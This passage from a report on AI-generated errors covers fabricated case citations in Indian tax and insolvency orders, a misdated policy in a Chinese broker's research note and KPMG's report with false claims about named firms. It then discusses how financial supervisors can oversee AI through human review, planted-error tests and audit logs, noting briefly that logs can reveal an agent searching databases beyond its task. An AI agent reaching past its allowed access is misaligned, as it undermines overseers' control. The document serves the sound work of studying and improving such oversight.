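In December 2025, a state tax officer cited three judgments in cancelling the GST registration of **Faiz Enterprise**, which the firm needed to charge the tax. The Gujarat High Court noted that one judgment did not exist and that the other two had different citations from those given and did not apply (Kanoi, *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments*, 2026). The firm raised the problem in the High Court after asking the tax authority to restore its registration and losing an appeal (Taxo.online, *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside*, 2026).

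The officer, who was still on probation, apologised in court and blamed inexperience. On 20 August 2026, the court quashed the cancellation and the decisions that had upheld it, and told the tax authority to start again with a new notice.

| Order | Who raised the false citations | Review that had upheld the order | Time until a court or tribunal intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye Trust | The tribunal itself, according to its recall notice | None | 8 days |
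| Essel Infraprojects | The suspended director's lawyer | Appeal tribunal | 22 months |
| Marhabba Overseas | The company's lawyer | None recorded | 5 months |
| Vijay Gadiya | Gadiya | Gujarat High Court | 11 months |
| Faiz Enterprise | The firm | Tax appeal authority | 8 months |

### The duties the courts imposed

In its July judgment, the Supreme Court of India declared zero tolerance for citing AI-generated precedents without verification. It said that a lawyer who does so commits misconduct, and that a judge who relies on such material commits a serious lapse. The court told the Bar Council of India, which regulates lawyers, to set up a committee and draft rules with penalties. It did not define verification.

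The Gujarat tax administration set the most detailed duties two days before the final hearing in the Faiz case, and LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) summarises them. When an AI tool finds a judgment, statute, rule, circular or notification, officers must check it against primary official sources. They must confirm that a judgment is authentic and still good law, and if the tool has paraphrased its central reasoning, they must reproduce the original paragraph. They must also consider the judgments that the taxpayer cites and do their own legal reasoning.

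The High Court declared any violation of these instructions a contempt of court, as Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* also reports. But the state administration addressed the instructions only to its own staff, and the officers in the Marhabba and Gadiya cases worked for the central GST authority and customs, respectively. In *MS J M JAIN PROP SH JEETMAL CHORARIA versus UNION OF INDIA*, the Delhi High Court told tax departments more generally to take full responsibility for citations they obtain from AI.

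The Supreme Court's draft regulations on AI, published in June 2026, cover courts, tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* (2026) points out that the draft provides no equivalent oversight of officers who decide cases inside government departments. A financial supervisor whose staff fine banks would need its own rules for the same reason.

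Whatever the rules, a citation must be checked against a source other than the tool that produced it. A footnote to the July judgment describes a British case in which a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons accepted an invented quotation from a statute. When the judge asked about the quotation, the firm replied with a misleading explanation that its software had also written.

### What a citation look-up would have caught

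The court records and Dhankar's account describe 17 faulty citations in four of the orders. The table sorts them by what an official would have found by looking up each citation and comparing the parties, court and reference, without reading the judgment.

| Order | No such judgment | Real reference, but some details do not match | All details match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye Trust | 2 | 1 | 1 |
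| Essel Infraprojects | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Marhabba Overseas | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Faiz Enterprise | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **4** |

A look-up would have flagged 13 of the 17 citations. It takes a minute or two per citation, so any authority can check every one. The other four would have passed because they led to real judgments. The insolvency tribunal had attributed invented paragraphs to two of these judgments, and the other two were on unrelated subjects.

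It would be a mistake for an official to treat the seven mismatches as typing errors. Correcting "Madras" to "Jharkhand" in the Marhabba order would have produced an accurate citation to a judgment that supported the taxpayer. If officials had deleted the six invented cases and only corrected the citation details in the seven mismatches, 11 of the 17 faulty citations would have stayed in the orders.

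The next check is to search the judgment for the quoted words. This would have exposed all three invented paragraphs in the insolvency order. If the authority has the full judgments, the exact-wording search described earlier for chatbots could do this automatically. The Gujarat instructions require officers to reproduce the original paragraph when an AI tool has paraphrased it. They should require the same when the tool presents text as a quotation, since the false passages in the insolvency order looked like quotations.

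Even a genuine quotation can mislead, because judgments usually summarise both sides' arguments before deciding, and the quoted paragraph may state a position that the court goes on to reject. Someone has to read enough of the judgment to see what question the court was answering, which side won and whether the facts were similar. Supreme Court Observer recommends checking the relevant paragraph against the point it is meant to support, and recording both the use of AI and the checks.

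Reading a judgment takes longer than looking it up, but much less time than repairing the damage. The insolvency tribunal could have read all six judgments in three hours, at half an hour each.

The 17 citations are not a representative sample of AI errors in official orders, because they come from cases in which somebody noticed a problem, and invented judgments are the easiest errors to notice. Undetected errors probably include a higher share of real judgments cited for the wrong point, so a look-up would catch a smaller share of all errors than the 13 in 17 it catches here.

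### Should one false citation cancel a decision?

Under the July ruling, courts must set aside a decision if even "an iota" of fake or hallucinated material enters it, whether or not the material affected the result. This spares courts from working out how much each citation contributed. An official who relied on six false precedents can't save the order by arguing afterwards that the other reasons were sufficient. The rule gives authorities a strong incentive to check, since they can lose the whole case over one careless citation.

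The rule can harm a party that did nothing wrong. In the Essel case, the appeal tribunal had also relied on a clause that preserved the guarantee if the company merged with another, and that clause might have been enough for the bank to win. Instead, the bank had to start again almost two years later because of research that, according to the bank, the tribunal had done. The rule also encourages a losing party to search a sound decision for one bad citation to delay it.

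It is also unclear how far the rule extends. An invented judgment is plainly fake, but lawyers and officials misread real ones even without AI, and courts normally correct such errors without cancelling the whole order. In the Gadiya case, the Supreme Court of India described the misused real judgments as an apparent AI hallucination. If the consequences of a misreading depend on whether AI produced it, courts will need to know how an official prepared the order. A record of AI use would help, but officials have a reason not to keep one if they know it could get the order cancelled.

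Financial supervisors can avoid much of this difficulty by checking a decision before they issue it. They also need a clear power to withdraw one. The tribunal's quick withdrawal of the Buckeye Trust order was open to challenge if Dhankar is right about the tribunal's powers.

### Why appeals are a weak safeguard

In every case except Buckeye Trust, the error came to light because the losing party or its lawyer checked the citations. These parties had a lot at stake, whether a company's survival, a huge penalty, or the registration a firm needed for its business. People facing smaller penalties have less reason to check.

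Suppose an appeal costs 500,000 rupees and has a 60% chance of cancelling the order. If the order is cancelled, there is a 50% chance that the authority decides the case again and imposes the same penalty. The chance of escaping the penalty is therefore 30%, so an appeal is worth its cost only if the penalty exceeds about 1.7 million rupees (500,000 ÷ 0.3). An authority could issue many fines below that amount, citing invented precedents, before anyone found it worthwhile to appeal.

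A party that can afford to appeal may not think to check whether the cited judgments exist. In the Essel director's first appeal, the arguments recorded by the Supreme Court of India concerned the restructuring and the loan documents, not the citations. Appeal judges may not check either. The Supreme Court observed that courts implicitly trust lawyers who cite precedents and that verifying every precedent would be a hardship. Judges have even more reason to trust citations in an order by a tribunal or a public official.

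In three of the five cases, an appeal body upheld the order before anyone exposed the false material. This made the problem worse by giving the order more authority. The insolvency appeal tribunal also repeated the six citations in its own judgment, where another lawyer or an AI tool could find them.

Meanwhile, the order still affects the party it targets. Eight months passed between Faiz Enterprise losing its registration and winning in court, and the win entitled it only to a new notice and a fair hearing. The court or tribunal that intervened did not decide the underlying dispute in any of the five cases.

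Appeals are an even weaker check in financial supervision. A bank expects to deal with the same supervisor for many years and may accept a modest demand rather than fight it. Supervisory letters are also usually confidential, so outside lawyers and journalists, who examined the Buckeye Trust order, could not spot an invented rule or precedent in one.

Appeals are also unlikely to reveal errors in the firm's favour, such as the overlooked weakness in a recovery plan described earlier. Indian tax law deals with this by letting a senior official reopen, within two years of the end of the financial year in which it was made, an assessment that is both wrong and costly to the state. The Buckeye Trust case began this way, after a tax officer accepted the trust's declaration of zero income in a one-paragraph order and a commissioner found that the officer had never examined the transfer. A supervisor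 could similarly have senior staff review a random sample of favourable decisions, including the sources they cite.

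## False statements in published research that investors may rely on

In most of the Indian cases, the person who exposed the false citations was challenging an order that relied on them. Published research has no opposing party with the same reason to check it. Investors may read it in a hurry and act on it, and an error can stay public until somebody happens to notice it.

Two such errors became public in June 2026. A Chinese broker presented a two-year-old government policy as new, and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report after several organisations disputed its claims about them.

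### An old policy with a new date

On 9 June 2026, Founder Securities published its weekly research note on the Chinese property market, signed by two qualified analysts. They wrote that the State Council, China's cabinet, had met on 7 June and called for new measures to reduce the stock of unsold homes and stabilise the market. They also quoted the meeting's statement on property at length. This would have been important news to an investor in property companies.

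The statement was genuine, but it came from a meeting on 7 June 2024. The fullest account is by the *21st Century Business Herald*, reposted by 方正证券资讯 (2026), a news feed on an investors' forum, in *错把旧闻当新政！方正证券研报“大乌龙” 敲响AI投研合规警钟*. The newspaper's reporters compared the note with the records on the Chinese government's website and found that the quoted passage matched the 2024 record exactly. The State Council had also met on 5 June 2026, but did not discuss property policy. There was no meeting on 7 June 2026, according to the newspaper 经济参考报's *AI幻觉酿“研报乌龙” 券商投研乱象待治理* (2026). That day was a Sunday, which might have made a careful reader suspicious.

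Software that checked only whether the quotation was genuine would have missed the error, because only the year was wrong. But the year determined whether the policy was news to investors or something they had known about for two years.

Reporters suspected that the analysts had used AI but did not prove it. 创业板观察's *分析师用AI写研报搞了个大乌龙* (2026), a press report of 15 June, found nearly the same passage on self-published web pages, dated 6 June 2026. It concluded that an AI tool had probably picked up false information from the web. People in the industry told reporters that a complete passage with the wrong date is typical of an LLM. A model could also have produced the error without such a page, by reproducing the old text from its training data and attaching the current year.

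But an analyst who copied the passage by hand from a misdated page would have made the same mistake. The reports do not show that the pages were published before the note, and a page dated 6 June does not explain why the analysts wrote 7 June. 经济参考报 reports that the cause is undetermined. Founder had not answered the *21st Century Business Herald*'s questions by 17 June.

Even so, the headlines of 创业板观察 and 观察者网's *虚构国务院楼市新政，方正证券AI写研报闹乌龙* (2026) present AI use as fact. Anyone who collects AI incidents from headlines, by hand or with software, would record a suspected cause as an established one.

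Weak review is a plausible explanation whether or not AI was used. Weekly notes follow a template, and 创业板观察 points out that analysts often do not trace familiar-sounding policy statements back to the source. Founder had increased its number of analysts by more than half in a year, to 91, while its commission income from research clients fell. 观察者网 suggests that the firm may have rewarded quantity over quality, though it offers no direct evidence. It also notes that in 2020 the regulator in Hunan province found that a Founder analyst had sent clients a report without a compliance review.

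### KPMG's examples of AI agents

KPMG's report *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* gave examples of organisations using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It described the Swiss bank UBS as integrating agents into investment advice, risk management and compliance.

GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the 45 references behind these examples. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, first looked for the source of each reference. It then judged whether the sources it could identify supported KPMG's claims. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this picture:

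| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Not assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Real source, but altered title or other details | 11 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Too vague to trace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Accurate references did not guarantee accurate claims. Only one of the five accurate references fully supported what KPMG had written, compared with 11 of the 28 altered ones. The accurate reference for UBS led to a real magazine article about the bank's use of a Microsoft AI platform, but GPTZero found no description of agents in it. Checking only that the article existed would have missed the problem, as it would have with the Indian precedents.

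Several errors suggest that someone asked an AI tool to find examples of AI agents and that the tool presented unsuitable sources as examples. The "agents" in an article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human employees. The source for the railway company JR East was a 2019 press release that did not mention AI. GPTZero infers from this pattern that KPMG used an AI research tool and that nobody checked the result. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) describes the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

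GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and it sometimes had to guess which source KPMG meant. Its verdicts also do not prove that a claim is false, because a company may use agents that the cited article does not mention.

The *Financial Times* obtained stronger evidence by asking the organisations described in KPMG's report, as Kaufmann (2026) recounts in *Mesterséges intelligencia hallucinációival volt tele a mesterséges intelligencia előnyeiről szóló KPMG-jelentés*. UBS said the report's statements about it were factually wrong, Swiss Federal Railways said those about it were inaccurate, and Transport for London said those about it were misleading. KPMG had also written that NHS Greater Manchester, part of Britain's health service, used agents to predict hospital readmissions, sort patients and automate referrals. A spokesperson said this did not really match the apparent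 source, a press release about a lung cancer tool.

According to the AI Incident Database, KPMG published the report on 28 October 2025. Kaufmann reports that KPMG removed it from some of its websites on 11 June 2026. By then the false statements had been public for about seven and a half months, whereas the press exposed the error in the Founder note after six days. Anyone could check the date of a cabinet meeting against a public record, but checking the statements about UBS meant reading a source closely or asking the bank.

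In a statement quoted in City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG said it was reviewing how it came to publish the report and that it expected staff to validate AI content and verify independent sources. That expectation evidently did not ensure that staff carried out the checks.

### How one error acquires several sources

If AI was involved, the Founder error probably began with a web page that gives the wrong year. An AI tool would have retrieved the page and put the statement into a draft, perhaps without the link. The analysts then signed the draft, and the broker distributed it through financial data platforms. Another firm's tool can then find the statement in a professional research note, which looks far more reliable than the original page.

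Reporters have not confirmed the first two steps for Founder, but GPTZero documented the later ones for KPMG. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report and repeated some of its claims. ChatGPT and Gemini also cited the report in answers to users. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* reports that GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls the resulting errors "secondary hallucinations". The second tool may work perfectly, since it accurately reproduces what a published source states.

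One repeated claim, which KPMG attributed to its own research, was that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71% for a similar statement. GPTZero acknowledges that the difference may have an innocent explanation, such as the 55% coming from another survey. But a reader who finds 55% in three articles cannot tell from them that KPMG also published a higher figure.

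Repetition makes a false claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a publication that checks claims independently prints a claim 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each such publication that prints the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by nine. If the odds were even at first, three of them raise the probability to 99.9% (9³ = 729 to 1). If two of the three copied the claim from the first without checking it, the probability is only 90%.

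A search tool that counts matching passages would treat the two situations alike. To tell them apart, it would have to trace each article to its source and count articles with the same source as one. This is difficult when the articles do not name their source, and an LLM that summarises them may omit it even when they do.

### Effects on investors and the response of regulators

The press coverage of the two cases does not report that the false statements affected prices or led to any investment decision. 经济参考报 quotes warnings that errors in research could mislead investors and disrupt pricing, but gives no example of this from the Founder note.

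A small effect would be hard to detect. Researchers usually estimate how much a share's price would have moved with the market that day and compare this with its actual movement. If the difference for a property company has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, an effect of one point would be within normal variation. Other property news that week would also complicate the comparison. The lack of a documented effect therefore does not prove that nobody traded on the note.

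China's securities regulator had no specific rule on research written with AI, although general rules already required brokers to manage their sources and review research before publication. The analysts who sign a note are primarily responsible for it. On 17 June, the regulator's chair, Wu Qing, said at a forum in Shanghai that the regulator would issue guidance on AI in capital markets at an appropriate time. Wu also promised strict action against the use of AI for illegal stock tips, rumours and illegal trading. The *21st Century Business Herald* reported Wu's remarks in its article on Founder but did not describe them as a response to the note. Coverage up to 18 June mentions no penalty for the error.

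The coverage of KPMG likewise mentions no action by a regulator. The consequences in similar cases have come mainly from clients and publicity. City AM reports that Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in October 2025 for a report with AI-related errors, and that EY withdrew a study of loyalty programmes in May 2026.

### Supervisors as readers and publishers

Supervisors read the same notes and reports as investors. An analyst surveying how banks use AI could have added UBS to a list of banks with agents in compliance and planned an inspection on that basis. If a misdated policy appeared both in the news and on social media, a market-monitoring tool such as the European Central Bank's Delphi could also wrongly treat it as fresh news with two sources.

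A supervisor's errors can do more damage when it publishes them, because investors act on its announcements. Suppose an authority means to announce that a bank must meet a higher capital requirement from January 2028, but a drafting tool writes January 2027. Investors may conclude that the bank has to issue new shares within months, and sell their shares. The bank's denial may not reassure them, because they expect the supervisor to know its own requirements.

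The usual check of going to the original source also fails. A journalist who doubts the date will look on the supervisor's website and find 2027 there. The same problem arises if a supervisor copies a wrong market figure from a broker's note into its annual report. The broker can later cite the supervisor for the figure, and the two documents will appear to confirm each other.

### Checks before publication

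The first safeguard is to trace every date and figure to its original source. For a government decision, the source is the record of the body that made it; for a bank's capital ratio, it is the report the bank submitted. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, proposes in 经济参考报 that brokers link all policies and data to a verifiable source. Tian would also bar AI from supplying policy dates and key figures directly and require a person to review them.

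This check would have exposed the Founder error within minutes. It takes longer for a document like KPMG's, because someone has to read each source. KPMG's report stayed public for more than seven months, but checking its 45 references at ten minutes each would have taken seven and a half hours.

The author should also check any statement about an identifiable organisation with that organisation. UBS could have corrected the passage about itself before KPMG published it. A supervisor has to be more careful, because a draft may contain confidential information or reveal a decision that would move the bank's share price. The supervisor can send the bank only the factual sentences, and should ask for evidence if the bank disputes them, since a firm may also deny a true statement that is unwelcome.

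A named person other than the author should then confirm the important facts and record which source they opened for each. Two analysts signed the Founder note, but their signatures did not show whether either had looked at the government's website. One broker interviewed by the *21st Century Business Herald* requires analysts to compare AI-assisted data with the original sources, then puts the text through the same review as any other research. This is enough only if that review covers basic facts as well as the argument.

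Tian also recommends recording what AI changed in a document and who was using it. For a supervisor, the record should include the tool, its version, the prompts and the pages it retrieved. Such a record would have shown whether AI caused the Founder error. An authority that discovers a misdated web page can also use the record to find every other draft that relied on it, which helps limit the damage. However, the record cannot show that a statement is true, and it may miss text that staff paste from a private chatbot.

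Some errors will still get through, and removing the document is not enough to correct them. The Founder note was gone from the data platforms Wind and iFinD by 17 June, but readers who had already downloaded it could not tell from its removal which statement was false. KPMG's report had several national versions, so its publisher had more than one copy to withdraw.

A supervisor should publish a correction as soon as it has confirmed an error, giving the false statement, the correct one and the time of the change. If the error could affect prices, the supervisor should release the correction to everyone at the same time, so that nobody can trade on early knowledge of it. It should also notify data platforms and publications that repeated the error. The correction should stay at the document's original web address, where people and search tools that follow old links will find it.

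## Human review and who answers for the output

KPMG expected its staff to validate AI content, but its report contained false statements about UBS and others. Financial supervisors also usually rely on human review as their last safeguard, with a person checking each output and able to correct or reject it before anyone uses it. How well this works depends on how many errors reviewers notice, whether they have the time and authority to act, and who has to answer for the errors they miss.

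### One tool under the BIS governance model

The BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) proposes how central banks could organise these responsibilities. A task force of central banks from seven countries in the Americas, including Brazil, Mexico and the United States, prepared it. The task force found no entirely new approaches to managing AI risks and recommends adapting central banks' existing controls. Its proposals are not binding.

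Prenio's survey describes a tool that reviews recovery plans, with a central team sending its findings to supervisors in a spreadsheet. Under the BIS model, a committee with members from several departments would first decide whether the tool fits the authority's risk appetite. The task force suggests starting with non-critical internal processes, which would favour a tool that drafts meeting notes over one that reviews recovery plans.

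The authority would then give the tool a risk rating, which the task force bases on the sensitivity of the information the model learns from, reads and produces. Recovery plans are highly confidential, so the tool would get a high rating. A chatbot that searches only the public rulebook would get a low one, although it could wrongly tell an examiner that a bank had complied with a limit. An authority should therefore also rate each tool by the harm a wrong answer could do.

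An **inventory** lists every AI tool the authority uses, so that someone can manage and monitor each one. A useful entry for the recovery-plan tool would name its owner, the model version, the documents it reads and the decisions its findings inform. The inventory will miss a public chatbot that an analyst uses without permission. The task force suggests looking for such use in the authority's network traffic, but this would not reveal use on a private phone.

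The **three lines of defence** divide responsibility for a risk among the people who create it, those who set the rules for managing it and those who audit both.

| Line | Who this could be | Task for the recovery-plan tool |
|---|---|---|
| First | The central team and the supervisors who use the spreadsheet | Test the tool, check its findings against the plan and correct errors |
| Second | Risk and compliance staff | Set testing rules, challenge the first line's risk assessment and report to the AI committee |
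| Third | Internal auditors | Check independently whether the controls work |

If the tool leaves out a condition in an annex, such as a foreign regulator's approval for a sale, a supervisor should find the omission by reading the annex. If supervisors keep missing such conditions, the risk staff should ask why the central team's tests did not include them. The auditors could ask someone to review a few plans from scratch and compare the results with the finished assessments.

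The three lines add little protection if they all rely on the same information. If the risk staff judge the tool by the number of errors supervisors report, and the auditors only confirm that the risk staff collected those reports, neither group will learn of an error every supervisor overlooked.

Monitoring continues after launch because a tool's performance can change, for example when banks adopt a new template for their plans or the supplier replaces the model. The task force recommends software that continuously checks for such changes. Software can easily detect that plans have become longer or that the tool is flagging fewer gaps, but a person has to find out whether the plans have improved or the tool has started to miss gaps.

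**Incident reporting** means telling the AI committee about errors and investigating their causes. A supervisor who finds a wrong deadline in the spreadsheet can quickly correct it, but that fixes the error for only one bank. A report lets the central team search for the same mistake in other banks' results. Supervisors should also report errors they catch in time, since a colleague may have missed a similar one.

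The task force wants staff to treat all generative AI outputs as drafts for an expert to review. It gives publishing urgent AI-generated documents without proper review as an example of a practice to prohibit. It also warns that people may check authoritative-looking text less carefully, but does not estimate how many errors reviewers miss.

There is little evidence on how much governance of this kind reduces errors. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* reports that "structured governance" cut fabrications from 14.2% to 3.1% in a test on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. However, the test used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. It also tested several measures together, so it does not show how much human review contributed.

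### Is it enough that a person decides?

Supervisors usually promise that AI will only assist and that a person will decide, as the authority with the recovery-plan tool does. One good reason for this promise is that a supervisor may know something the plan leaves out, such as that the bank has already failed to find a buyer for a subsidiary. Another is that a bank that objects to a decision needs someone who can explain it and has the power to change it.

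In 2026, this promise was questioned, mostly because of AI agents at financial firms. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that in February industry participants told the Bank of England that the "human-in-the-loop" model, in which a person checks what AI does, was breaking down as firms used more AI. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates work on financial stability among the G20 countries and others, considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

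In her June speech *Agents of change*, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden (2026) similarly said that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that relying on a person to check all their actions was "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade or make payments, and suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. She did not propose removing human review from supervisory decisions.

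In a consultation report that month, the FSB set out its position and listed six common forms of human oversight. Its examples come from financial firms, so the supervisory examples in the table are new.

| Form of oversight | What people do | Possible use by a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | An analyst checks every finding about a recovery plan |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control and respond to automated alerts | Software warns staff that a chatbot is citing expired rules |
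| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Staff handle the questions a public chatbot can't answer |
| Human-in-command | Set limits on what AI may do | Senior staff bar a tool from grading banks |
| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | The authority takes a faulty query tool offline |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against an output | A bank challenges a finding and gets a fresh review |

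The FSB considers it appropriate for a person to approve every decision when accuracy matters more than speed, and gives the example of a health insurance claim. Accuracy also matters more than speed in most formal supervisory decisions. An authority may assess a few dozen recovery plans a year and take months over each, so its staff have time to read them.

Checking every step is much harder when an agent does the work. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* summarises the FSB's reasoning that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. One large bank's fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, which is too many for any team to check, so its analysts review less frequent decisions instead. An agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the analysts approve each rule before it takes effect.

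For market monitoring, a supervisor could likewise have staff approve the rules that trigger an alert instead of reading every news item. But a mistake in an approved rule affects every item the rule covers. If a rule does not check the date of a policy statement, as in the Founder case, it will produce the same false alert whenever the old statement reappears.

The officials are right that a signature at the end of a process is a weak control if the signatory had no realistic chance of finding the errors. Making one manager responsible for testing, staffing and withdrawing the tool can help, but an official can accept full responsibility for a recovery-plan assessment without knowing that the tool overlooked an annex. Somebody still has to look for errors, and the accountable manager has to know how often that person finds them.

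### What experiments show about reviewers

Some of the best evidence on automation bias among professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors' answers with a known diagnosis.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, while the other group's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the correct advice and 73.3% with the partly wrong advice.

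The difference of 11.6 percentage points is an average over all six cases. If the doctors did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, their scores on the other three were about 23 points lower. The experiment shows that a substantial course on AI did not stop wrong advice from lowering doctors' scores, but it had no group without AI, so it does not show whether they would have done better alone.

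Experience may help reviewers catch an AI system's errors, but an authority shouldn't assume that senior reviewers will catch them all. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all experience groups were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Only five radiologists were in the most experienced group, so the 46% figure is rough.

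People also miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe showed this in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), a study that did not involve AI advice. Over nine months, they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where few images show cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, knowing cancer would be common, they missed 12%.

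None of these experiments tested supervisors, whose work differs in important ways. An analyst can show that a quotation is false by looking it up, while an X-ray reader has to judge an image. But an omission in a 300-page plan may be harder to find than a spot on an image. In the Federal Reserve experiment, analysts often left the documents unopened, which suggests that the first difficulty is getting people to look.

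### Why a better tool can make review less useful

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 18 of the errors (60%) and misses 12. The authority then buys a better model that makes only five errors. The reviewer now rarely sees a mistake, so they read less carefully and catch 30% of the errors.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 30 | 5 |
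| Share the reviewer catches | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught, on average | 18 | 1.5 |
| Errors left, on average | 12 | 3.5 |
| Outputs read per error caught | 56 | 667 |

The authority is better off with the new model, since three or four errors remain instead of 12. But staff who use the outputs will be less likely to expect the remaining errors, and they may act on them without checking.

A smaller improvement in the model could even make the result worse. If errors fall from 30 to 15 and the reviewer catches only 10% of those 15, 13.5 remain, compared with 12 under the old model. In general, if the model makes *e* errors and the reviewer catches a share *c* of them, *e* × (1 − *c*) remain. With 15 errors, the reviewer must catch at least 20% to leave no more than 12.

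The same figures support the officials' doubts about checking every output. At ten minutes per output, review takes 167 hours. That is about nine hours per error caught with the old model and 111 hours with the new one. This may still be worthwhile if one error could lead to a bank losing its licence. For internal news summaries, the authority could probably use the time better.

### Practices that make review more effective

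One remedy for automation bias is for reviewers to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer. An analyst would read the key parts of a recovery plan, write down the main gaps and only then open the tool's spreadsheet. Fogliato and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

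The practice therefore reduces reliance on AI but does not necessarily make the final answer more accurate. If the tool is usually right, some reviewers will reject good advice to defend their first opinion. The practice also takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. An authority could reserve it for its most important decisions and for new staff, who need to learn how to do the review without AI.

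To estimate what share of errors reviewers miss, the central team plants errors in some outputs, for example by changing a deadline or deleting a condition, and counts how many of them the reviewers find. If they find 24 of 40, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. Relying on real errors would require reviewing far more outputs when the tool makes only five errors in 1,000 outputs.

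Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. Participants were searching images for objects, so this is only indirect evidence for reading AI-generated text.

Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble real ones, because reviewers who find every invented article number may still overlook a missing exception. The software must also remove each planted error before the output leaves review, or the test could put a false statement into a decision.

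In a **random full re-check**, a second analyst repeats the whole task without seeing the tool's output or the first reviewer's notes. This can reveal omissions, which a reviewer may never notice when checking only what the tool wrote. However, it finds few errors directly. If 0.35% of approved outputs are wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 16% chance of containing at least one error. Re-checks are mainly useful for showing what kinds of errors the normal process misses and for detecting a large deterioration.

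The FSB recommends review in proportion to the stakes. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs for ten minutes each would take 167 hours. If 100 of them feed into binding decisions, the authority could instead spend an hour on each of those and use the remaining 67 hours to re-check 67 of the other 900 in full. The BIS task force is more cautious and suggests extra validation and authorisation of generative AI even for lower-risk uses. That is sensible for a new tool, but staff will find it hard to sustain as the number of outputs grows.

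This approach rests more on simple arithmetic than on experiments, and it depends on rating the stakes correctly. A news summary is harmless until an analyst copies a figure from it into a draft penalty, so review should depend on how staff use an output as well as which tool produced it. Ranking findings by how often they recur, as in the BIS screening of capital contracts, cannot replace rating the stakes because frequency does not measure importance.

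Reviewers also need the right to reject findings. The FSB says meaningful oversight gives people enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A junior analyst may be formally allowed to reject a finding but hesitate if doing so delays a senior colleague's report. The FSB suggests performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. An authority that counts only completed files would encourage reviewers to put speed before quality.

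The FSB also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations without changing them. This pattern can indicate that they are not reading the outputs, but it is weak evidence when the tool is rarely wrong. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 200 has about a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a perfect reviewer would approve them all. Planted errors would distinguish this reviewer from one who approves everything automatically.

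**Audit logs** add what people did with an output to the record of tool, prompts and sources described earlier. For the recovery-plan tool, a log should also include:

- the original output and every later change
- which source passages the reviewer opened
- who approved the result, when and for what use

For agents, the FSB adds the intermediate steps, the tools and data the agent used, and the agent's account of whether it succeeded. This information can show when an agent searches databases it does not need for its task.

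A log can show that a reviewer approved a 300-page assessment within a minute, but it can't prove that a reviewer read the pages they opened. Staff may avoid the logged tool if managers use the record mainly to punish mistakes, so managers should give staff credit for reporting errors promptly.

Some authorities are also experimenting with a second AI system as a reviewer. A May 2026 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together securities regulators, calls this "AI as a judge", according to The Asian Banker. Fatigue doesn't affect such a system after 900 correct outputs, but it may make the same errors as the first model. Its miss rate needs the same kind of testing as a human reviewer's.

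Of these practices, judging first has the most direct experimental support, and the experiments show that it reduces agreement with AI. Planted errors and random re-checks are well-founded ways to measure performance, and there is some indirect evidence that planted errors also improve it. The case for a right to reject and for audit logs rests mainly on experience of how organisations work. An authority can test any of these practices by introducing it in half its review teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many planted errors each half finds.

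### Rules for firms and rules for authorities

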